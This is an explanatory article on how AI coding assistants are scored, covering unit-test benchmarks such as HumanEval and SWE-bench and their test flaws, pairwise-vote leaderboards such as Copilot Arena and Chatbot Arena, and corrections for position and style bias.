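# Developer Preferences and Functional-Correctness Tests in the Evaluation of AI Coding Assistants

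## How code from AI assistants is scored

AI coding assistants are programs that write or change software at a programmer's request. They run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. They come in three main forms. An inline completion tool suggests the next few lines in the code editor as the programmer types, and the programmer can accept them with a keypress. A chat assistant takes a request in ordinary language and replies with code, and the programmer then copies the code, corrects it or asks for another version. A coding agent has more freedom. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step until it returns a finished change. On a shared project, it usually submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that someone reviews and then merges or rejects.

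Companies choose between AI coding assistants partly by published rankings, and AI laboratories cite these rankings when they announce new models. Most rankings are based on one of two measurements. Researchers either run the code against tests and count the passes, or show people two outputs for the same request and record which one they pick. The two methods often rank the same models differently.

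### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test is a small program that calls a piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. For a sorting function, a test might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and check for 1, 2, 3. Code is functionally correct if it behaves as required. Researchers can't try every input, so they treat code as correct if it passes all the tests they have.

Earlier work often scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Two programs can look quite different and compute the same thing, and the team found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They also pointed out that developers rely on tests when they accept new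 code. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. It is a static benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers can score without live users.

A language model can give a different answer each time, so a single attempt says little about it. The usual measure is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem passes all its tests. One could draw k samples and see whether any passes, but that estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of samples n, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

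pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no passing solution. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If 3 of a problem's 10 samples pass (n = 10, c = 3), the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five samples, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the chance of success on each try would instead give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this simpler method is biased, and its estimates are too low on average.

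The score depends heavily on k, the number of programs sampled per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred programs passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer waiting for an inline completion wants to see one suggestion and typically has no tests yet for finding a working program among many, so pass@1 is the closer guide for most everyday use.

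### Tests on real repositories

HumanEval problems are short and self-contained, unlike most software work. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved a reported issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

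For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix. It must write a patch, a set of edits to the files, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch resolves the issue, and the regression tests, a median of 51 per task, check that it has not broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

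Some of those tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests fitted the task badly, so OpenAI released a filtered subset, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and that 500 were kept. Scores on this subset became the standard figure in announcements of new models. Its tests still came from the original pull requests. The developers had written them to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to make them separate every correct solution from every incorrect one.

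### When a pass or a fail misleads

Incorrect code can pass if the tests are too weak to catch the mistake. One HumanEval problem requires a function that returns the sorted, unique elements shared by two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which in Python does not preserve their order, but the tests used only a few short lists, and the output for those was still correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) exposed this and many similar errors by expanding HumanEval's tests about eightyfold. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k, and two open models that had scored below ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it on the expanded ones.

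Tests from real repositories can also accept wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a Python web framework, in which the fix must send a database password to another program as text. A correct patch converts the password to text first. The project's test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues added tests for relevant lines of code that no test had reached. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and generated further tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

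Estimates of this error vary with the strictness of the check. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and a manual analysis of 251 patches from one early agent in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an automated auditor that wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the original developer's fix, and rejected 26.8% of the patches. That figure probably includes some acceptable patches, since a reasonable repair can differ from the original fix on an input that the issue never mentioned. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had the same problem with their own new tests, which required behaviour specific to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. They had to revise or remove those tests before reporting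 results.

A failing result is misleading when the tests require something that the task description left open or never mentioned. This was one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

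In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced one specific implementation. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the original fix had added but whose name did not appear in the issue. An agent that solved the problem without a function of that name failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour outside the description. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues with one function, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

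The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing, and not to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, which is still enough to matter at the top of the leaderboard. If no fair solution could pass any of the 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the leading models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, and some were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce an original fix, or large parts of one, from memory. This worsens the problem of narrow tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that the tests require but the task doesn't state. Passing such a test may be better evidence of memory than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI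 had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the stated requirements didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew the advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated pipeline had marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human reviewers had marked 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without the labels for individual tasks.

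In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) independently checked the strict tests in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They had two language models read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public Pro tasks. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of these passes would be expected from loosening any test. When they forced the same loosening on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than the 61% alone.

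Counting the rescued patches as correct would raise scores among the top 30 submissions by up to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points. A score near 80% on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be too low or too high by ten points or more. The errors also differ between agents, so they do not cancel out in a ranking.

### Pairwise votes and the Bradley-Terry model

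Pairwise preferences let people judge the output itself, whereas tests require somebody to specify the right behaviour in advance. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where users type any request, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for the better one. They can also vote for a tie or mark both answers as bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. Chiang and colleagues preferred comparisons to absolute marks because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. Votes can also come from ordinary work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two inline completions and counted the keypress that accepted one of them as a vote.

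The simplest ranking would be each model's share of wins. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out, that ignores the strength of the opponents: a mediocre model that mostly meets weak ones will look good. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

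A computer then searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. The win rate between two models depends only on the gap between their strengths. With a gap of zero, each model wins half the time. With a gap of 0.4, the stronger model wins about 60% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) is about 0.60. Voters can therefore prefer the lower-ranked model two times in five even when the other model's lead on a leaderboard looks clear.

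Gaps in strength add up, so if model A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, then A leads C by 0.8 and should win about 69% of their comparisons, even if no voter ever saw the two together. This lets a platform rank dozens of models without collecting votes on every pair. It relies on the strong assumption that each model has a single strength, whatever the task and whoever is voting. If voters prefer A for web pages and C for algorithms, the fitted strengths will depend on the mix of requests. The strengths are also relative, so a model can rank first with code that does not work if its rivals' code is worse. Because the strengths are estimated from a limited number of votes, Chiang and colleagues calculate a margin of error for each and rank one model above another only when their margins do not overlap.

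### Comparing two rankings

A pass rate and a Bradley-Terry strength have different units, so researchers compare the orders they produce. The usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), with 0 meaning no overall tendency to agree. For n models without ties it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose tests put five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and voters put them in the order B, C, A, E, D. Model A has moved two places and each of the others one, so the squared differences add up to 8, and the correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

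With so few models, the placement of a single model can greatly change the correlation. If the voters kept B, C, D and E in the same order as the tests but moved A from first to last, the correlation would drop to 0. Comparisons of coding leaderboards can include ten models or fewer, so small differences between correlations deserve little weight. A low correlation also doesn't show which ranking is the better guide, or whether the two measure different things.

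### What a passing function can still get wrong

Much of what programmers care about lies outside the usual tests. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an assistant for a function, `customers_in`, that returns the names of the active customers in a city. The developer adds that it should open the database through the project's own `get_db()` function. The assistant produces this:

```python
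import sqlite3

def customers_in(c):
    x = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    r = x.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE city = '" + c + "'")
    return [t[3] for t in r if t[7] != 2]
```

The developer's only test checks that the function returns Berg and Dahl for Oslo. It does, and the test passes.

Readability is how easily another programmer can follow the code. In this function, the names `c`, `x`, `r` and `t` aren't descriptive, and a reader has to open the database to learn that column 3 holds the name and that a 2 in column 7 marks a closed account. Maintainability is how easily programmers can change the software later without breaking it. This function selects columns by position, so if a colleague inserts a new column near the start of the table, the function may return phone numbers instead of names without showing an error message.

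Security is the code's resistance to deliberate misuse. The function pastes the city straight into the database query, so a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the city receives the active customers of every city. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. Software engineers call all three non-functional qualities, meaning properties of code other than what it computes.

Fit to user intent is whether the code does what the person asked for and evidently meant. The developer wanted the connection to go through `get_db()`, perhaps to switch databases later, and the function ignores this. In a similar example from *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for Fibonacci numbers from a `for` loop, and a recursive function returns the right numbers and passes the tests but breaks the instruction. *SWE-IF* treats instruction following, which means obeying explicit constraints like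 this one, as something a program can check automatically. Intent is broader because it also covers things the user never thought to spell out. *ISO/IEC 25010*, arc42's summary of the international standard for software quality, defines functional suitability as meeting "stated and implied needs" and lists it as one of nine characteristics of a good product.

Correctness tests can also catch some of these problems. The function above crashes on the Italian city of L'Aquila because the apostrophe ends the quoted text in the query too early, so a test with that name would have exposed the security flaw. A short automatic check could also enforce the `get_db()` instruction. Confusing names and designs that will age badly are harder to check automatically, so some benchmark makers have turned to the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026),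 a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has criteria for design as well as correctness, and a solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. The best model when the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

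## Paired votes inside the code editor

On a website like Chatbot Arena, people vote on code away from the project they are working on. Copilot Arena, a free extension that Chi and colleagues launched in 2024, moved the vote into Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. It replaced the programmer's usual completion tool. Its ranking of ten models barely resembled the rankings on static benchmarks. All ten models date from 2024, so the ranking is outdated for choosing an assistant. The disagreement with the benchmarks is still of interest, but its significance depends on how Copilot Arena collected the votes.

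### Two completions and a keypress

When the programmer pauses for half a second, the extension sends the surrounding code to two models and shows their completions one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and shift+tab the bottom one. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote, and the extension reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chi and colleagues randomized which model appeared on top. They also held back the faster completion until both were ready, so that no model could win by arriving first. The wait had a cost, because programmers accepted fewer completions the longer they had to wait, and each pair is as slow as its slower member. The team therefore estimated the delay of every pair from past use and picked the pair of models i and j with probability

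p(i, j) = exp(θᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(θₖₗ/τ)

where the sum runs over all pairs. A computer adjusts the θ values to reduce the expected delay. The constant τ limits how far the fast pairs can crowd out the slow ones: the larger it is, the closer all pairs come to equal odds. With τ between 5 and 10, the median delay fell from 1.61 seconds under equal odds to 1.07 seconds. Slow pairs met less often as a result, and the Bradley-Terry model had to infer more about them from other matches.

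Another difficulty was that programmers often insert code in the middle of a file, where a completion has to fit the text on both sides. Some coding models are trained on this task, but most chat models are not, and they tend to repeat code that is already there. For example, the right completion for the gap in `return ___ * height` is `width`, but a chat model may output the whole line, which would produce `return return width * height * height`.

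Chi and colleagues exploited this habit by prompting the model to repeat a little of the code before the gap, write the missing code, and then repeat a little of the code after it. The extension then deletes whatever overlaps with the file, which in this example leaves `width`. On 1,640 gap-filling problems made from HumanEval, this method raised the pass@1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56.1% to 73.0% and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 7.4% to 49%. It helped in 93% of the combinations of model and prompt format they tried. Without it, models would have lost many votes because of misplaced text rather than bad code.

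### The votes and the pull of the top position

Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. Their files covered 103 programming languages, and Python was the most common at 49%. Algorithm problems like those in many benchmarks made up only 18% of the work, and the rest included web pages, server code and machine learning. The amount of code around the cursor also varied far more than in benchmarks. The median was about 1,600 characters, but the longest 5% of cases exceeded 18,000, compared with about 2,500 for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style problems.

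DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest, with Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, close behind. Five models followed with nearly equal strengths, and Qwen 2.5 Coder and GPT-4o mini came last. The gaps were modest. On the first public leaderboard, which had nine models, Chi and colleagues put the best 112 points above the worst. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so the best model would beat the worst about 66% of the time.

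Position on the screen affected users' votes much more than the choice of model did. Users picked the top completion in 86% of votes. An early post by Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) gives win rates by position for two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of the time on top and 23.4% at the bottom, and Gemini Flash won 85% and 12.8%. Averaged over both positions, the two models' win rates differ by only about six points, while each model's win rate was more than sixty points higher on top than at the bottom.

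Randomizing the order keeps this position bias from favouring any one model, but a vote decided by position still doesn't show which completion the user preferred. Users do seem to have read the completions, since the median vote came 7 seconds after they appeared, and even votes for the top one took a median of 6 seconds, compared with 9 for the bottom one. Nearly all the difference between Claude and Gemini Flash appeared when their completions were at the bottom, where users had to pass over the top suggestion to choose them.

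### How firm the correlations are

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, three static benchmarks of Python tasks. All three Spearman correlations were near zero. Their ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, particularly with its votes on coding requests. They concluded that human feedback probably captures something that static benchmarks don't measure.

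A standard approximation shows how uncertain a correlation based on ten models is. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Converting the two results back gives an approximate 95% interval. For r = 0.10 and n = 10, z is also about 0.10 and the margin is 1.96/√7, or 0.74. The limits of −0.64 and 0.84 convert back to correlations of −0.57 and 0.69. The same calculation for all five comparisons gives:

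| Copilot Arena compared with | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmarks | 0.10 | −0.57 to 0.69 |
| | −0.10 | −0.69 to 0.57 |
| | −0.15 | −0.71 to 0.53 |
| Chatbot Arena, all votes | 0.48 | −0.21 to 0.85 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding votes | 0.62 | −0.02 to 0.90 |

These intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because some benchmarks had scores for only eight or nine of the models. With eight models, the interval for 0.62 would run from −0.15 to 0.92.

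The intervals for 0.10 and 0.62 mostly overlap. If the two correlations were independent, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in four. That estimate is rough because both correlations involve the same Copilot Arena ranking and so are not independent. The three results near zero are also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they come from the same few models.

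The votes are also noisy. The margins of error of the five middle models all overlap, so their order is very uncertain. Reversing those five and leaving the rest in place gives a ranking that correlates only 0.76 with the original. A benchmark that matched programmers' true preferences perfectly could therefore still have a correlation well below 1 with the ranking from the votes.

We can be fairly confident that the programmers' ranking was not a near copy of any of the three benchmark rankings, since a correlation of 0.9 lies far outside all three intervals. It is plausible that votes in the editor agree with votes on the web and not with tests, but this stronger claim rests on very little data.

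### Different tasks or different criteria

If the disagreement is real, it has at least two possible causes. Programmers in the editor may be giving the models different tasks from those in the benchmarks, and a model that is good at competition problems may be worse at web pages. Or the difference in tasks may matter less than the difference in how the code is judged. Tests measure only whether code behaves correctly, whereas a programmer may value code that is readable, or nearly right and easy to fix, such as a completion that fails every test because of one wrong variable name but still saves a lot of typing.

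Chi and colleagues mostly favour the first explanation, and they looked for evidence of it by splitting the votes into contrasting groups and comparing each pair of models' win rates between the groups. They counted a shift of more than 16.6 percentage points as significant. That threshold marks the largest tenth of the changes they saw and does not come from a statistical test. They also counted each shift twice, once for each model in the pair, so their 28 changes by task type correspond to 14 of the 45 pairs.

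| Feature | Groups compared | Pairs that shifted, of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | Frontend and backend work, algorithm design | 14 | 31.1% |
| Context length | Longest fifth, shortest fifth | 8 | 17.8% |
| Gap-filling | Code after the cursor, none after it | 7 | 15.6% |
| Programming language | Other languages, Python | 3 | 6.7% |

Group size explains some of the contrast between 31.1% and 6.7%. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair of models would have about 258. Splitting by language uses all of them, in roughly equal halves, so fewer than 1% of pairs would pass the cut-off by chance. Splitting by context length leaves only about 52 votes on each side, so about 9% would pass by chance. The task comparison also relies on small groups, since algorithm design was only 18% of the work, but 14 pairs is still well above the four or so that chance might produce with groups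 of that size.

Task type therefore probably affected which model won. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, did worse against four other models on frontend and backend work. Qwen 2.5 Coder also did worse on that work, as well as on long contexts and in languages other than Python. Chi and colleagues suspect that smaller models like Qwen had seen too much training data resembling the benchmarks. However, people who build web pages may also judge code differently from people who write algorithms, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of task type.

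The votes cannot show how much the difference in criteria adds, because nobody tested the completions that users were choosing between. Measuring it would require testing both completions in each pair and counting how often users picked one that failed over one that passed. The closer match with Chatbot Arena hints that criteria matter, because its voters produce a more similar ranking even though they judge rather different work. Only 40% of its coding requests contain any code, and 2.6% involve filling a gap. But that hint depends on the 0.62, whose interval extends below zero.

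### What an accepted completion leaves out

Most completions never received a vote. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, so the 11,604 votes cover about 0.3% of them, or 0.5% if each vote counts for both completions on the screen. In an early post, Arena reported a far higher ratio, with over 10,000 votes from over 100,000 completions. The two sources probably count completions differently, since a suggestion can become obsolete before it appears if the programmer keeps typing. On either count, the ranking is based on a small and unusual sample of what the models wrote.

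A vote was recorded only when a programmer accepted one of the two completions. If both were useless, the programmer kept typing and nothing was counted against either model. Programmers also had no way to record a tie. The Bradley-Terry strengths therefore reflect which model programmers prefer when at least one completion is acceptable, but not how often a model is helpful. The voters were also self-selected, since they had switched off their usual completion tool and were willing to send the code in their current file to a research server, which many companies would forbid.

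Programmers also vote very soon after seeing the code. Seven seconds is enough time to see whether a completion looks right, but not to run it or learn whether a colleague can maintain it. If a programmer accepts a completion, then finds a bug an hour later and deletes the code, the vote still counts. Chi and colleagues proposed, as a future improvement, tracking how long programmers keep the code they accept.

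Companies that sell completion tools can fill these gaps in other ways. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company runs generated code against tests and has a separate language model score its quality, relevance and helpfulness. Developers then try models side by side in their own work and comment on readability, trust and "taste". GitHub also compares versions on live users. A model that wins quick acceptances with faulty code has more chances to fail in this process than in a single vote.

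### Edit requests, judged by votes and by tests

Copilot Arena later added a second kind of vote. The programmer highlights some code and types a request, and two models each propose a change. LMArena's *Code Editing in Copilot Arena* ranks six models from about 3,000 of these votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the clear winner, and the margins of error for most of the others overlap. The requests were short, with a median of 34 characters, and informal, such as "fix the syntax please" or "make this code beautiful".

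Shorter answers tended to win, which Arena noted is the opposite of the usual pattern in chat. It also warned that the better models might simply be the ones that write less, and six models are too few to tell. For completions, Chi and colleagues found that longer ones won more often. Their result is firmer because they added length to the Bradley-Terry model, which let them estimate its effect vote by vote. The two findings may be compatible, since a longer completion saves more typing, while a longer edit means more changes to check in existing code.

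Edit requests are also where votes and tests come closest to covering the same work. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned real requests from an editor extension into a benchmark with tests. The team began with 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted, kept those in Python and JavaScript, and dropped near-duplicates, trivial requests and purely stylistic ones such as adding a comment. They managed to build working tests for 109 of the roughly 470 that remained. Translating these into other natural languages brought the total to 540.

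Five experienced programmers wrote the tests, and a second member of the team reviewed each set. The programmers had to work out what the user had meant, which was often hard. One request was just the word "remove". The user had highlighted nothing to delete, but the file contained faulty functions for removing the points and edges of a graph, so the user evidently wanted working versions. Chi and colleagues had first tried having a coding agent write the tests, but its tests often checked for particular text in the source code rather than the code's behaviour. Every model scored 0% on tests from a fully automated process.

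The best of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 64.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and no other model reached 60%. Three models scored above 60% on a slightly revised version with 545 problems, which Chi and colleagues published in 2026. Models did best at fixing bugs, averaging 52.2%, and worst at adding features, averaging 39.6%. The instructions for the hard problems were a little over a fifth of the usual length.

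Users accepted one of the two proposed edits 85.4% of the time. This rate is not comparable to the models' benchmark scores, so the difference does not show that users accepted a lot of broken code. Users saw two attempts at every request, including easy ones, while the benchmark gives each model one attempt at problems chosen to be difficult.

Five of the six models in the edit ranking also appear on the benchmark's leaderboard, where Chi and colleagues list pass rates:

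| Model | Score from edit votes | EDIT-Bench pass rate, 540 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1058 | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1024 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1011 | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1005 | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 993 | 48.7% |

The rank correlation is 0.7, much higher than the near-zero figures for completions, as would be expected if the tasks had caused most of the earlier disagreement. But with only five models, the approximate interval runs from −0.48 to 0.98, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one. The models' ranking on the tests is not stable either. On the core problems, before translation, Qwen ties with GPT-4o for second place and Llama comes last, as it did with the voters.

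Comparisons with other leaderboards include more models. Chi and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which use scores rather than ranks, between EDIT-Bench and three of these leaderboards. The correlation was 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, a set of editing exercises with tests, and 0.32 with SWE-bench, each over 17 models. It was 0.11 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes, over 30 models. Two of the reported p-values are inconsistent with the correlations and numbers of models. For example, a correlation of 0.11 among 30 models should have a p-value of about 0.56, not 0.01. The approximate confidence intervals are −0.27 to 0.65 for Aider Polyglot and −0.26 to 0.45 for Chatbot Arena.

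The Aider Polyglot result helps separate the effect of tasks from the effect of criteria, because both benchmarks judge edits by running tests. Any true disagreement between them must come from the tasks or from how each benchmark presents them to the model. The weak correlation is therefore some evidence that changing the tasks is enough to reorder models, even when the criterion stays the same. The Chatbot Arena result rules out close agreement but doesn't help explain the disagreement, since both the tasks and the standard of judgement differ.

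Attaching tests also changed which kinds of requests were included. Only 43% of the edits users requested were in Python, but Python accounts for 104 of the 113 problems in the paper's count by language (its stated total is 109). PHP made up 18% of requests but none of the problems. The team removed stylistic requests because it wanted challenging problems, but those are the requests where programmers' preferences are likely to reveal the most that tests miss. EDIT-Bench therefore makes the tasks more realistic without measuring what programmers want beyond working code.

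### What became of the platform

Copilot Arena kept growing for a while after the study. By April 2025, Chi and colleagues had counted 11,000 downloads and 25,000 votes. By then, Mistral had used the platform to test a new Codestral before release, and Inception Labs had done the same with Mercury Coder. In an autumn 2025 lecture, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Valerie Chen reported more than 30,000 votes from over 4,500 users and said the leaderboard was still live.

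Development then nearly stopped. In January 2026, the public code repository of Chi and colleagues had gone 30 days without a new issue or pull request. In March, Ecosyste.ms' *open-vsx.org "code-referencing" keyword*, an automatic index of software packages, listed the extension's latest version on one download site as a year old.

By then programmers were handing more of their work to agents, and a keypress is a poor measure of how well an agent did. As Chen pointed out, accepting a completion suggests it was good and typing on suggests it was bad, but a follow-up message to an agent could mean either. Her team developed a separate method for agents, called PULSE, which combines users' ratings with predicted ones.

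Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) announced Arena Mode on January 30 for Windsurf, the company's code editor. Two agents with hidden names work on the same request in the user's own project, and the user picks the better result. Cognition argued that people who vote on a website test models without their own code and tools.

Unlike Copilot Arena, Arena Mode did not hold back the faster answer. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in the first week and several surprising results, which the company attributed to speed. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on its low reasoning setting than on its high one. Cognition acknowledged that its own fast model, SWE-1.5, also did well. Votes under these rules reflect both the quality of the code and the time it took, so the ranking measures something different from Copilot Arena's. It may be closer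 to what programmers want from a tool, but it is less useful for comparing the quality of the code.

Arena Mode's ranking has ended too. Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first among 13 models in its final results, as of June 30. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished with 1,015 points and GPT-5.2 with 1,011, well within each other's margins of error, so that early upset had become a statistical tie.

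## Votes on web platforms and what predicts them

Web platforms collect far more votes on code than any editor extension has. By September 2025, Chatbot Arena had more than 800,000 votes on coding requests, compared with fewer than 12,000 in the Copilot Arena study. That many votes is enough to rate dozens of models and look for measurable properties that predict which ones win. In the fullest attempt, Zhong and colleagues found that following instructions about style and structure predicted the ratings about as well as passing tests did. This finding is weaker than it first appears, partly because of how the votes are produced.

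### Collecting and cleaning coding votes

Chatbot Arena (now Arena) bases its coding leaderboard on a subset of its general chat votes. It tags conversations by category and, by its own account, applies its usual ranking method to those tagged as coding. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted 280,000 coding votes among 1.5 million, or 19%. With a fifth of the votes, a category has margins of error more than twice as wide as those of the overall leaderboard.

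Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the coding tag once included prompts that merely resembled code, such as text with formatting marks. The company removed these prompts in October 2025 and recalculated the older scores. Arena also limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. Since September 2025 it has excluded voters whose choices look arbitrary.

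In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. The resulting votes involve more coding than Arena's other votes, but they also brought new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects within the Bradley-Terry model, so they no longer count towards an AI model's estimated strength.

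### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena had already used the same technique against a more familiar bias. People may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out, even if the content is no better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the model: the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The chance that answer A beats answer B becomes

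P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

where each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature. The computer estimates the γ values from the votes together with the strengths β. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ₁ absorbs the advantage, and a wordy model's β falls.

The adjustment divides the length difference by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). Length mattered far more than the other three features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

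Style also has a large effect on coding votes. Zhong and colleagues list the coding ratings of 30 models as of 18 September 2025, with and without style control. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 85 points without style control, which means it should win about 62% of their comparisons. Style control cuts that lead to one point and moves Claude 4 Opus from fifth place to first.

It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. An answer may be longer because it handles more errors or explains a difficult step, and the adjustment then removes some credit for real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that something like a worked explanation could make an answer both longer and better. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, with the same limitation. None of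 these features describes the code itself, so a model still gets credit for clear variable names and sensible structure, as it should, but also for code that merely looks competent.

### The dispute over private testing

The most detailed criticism of the platform is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which draws on two million comparisons. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper's main complaint is that large companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. The paper reports 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and 10 from Google.

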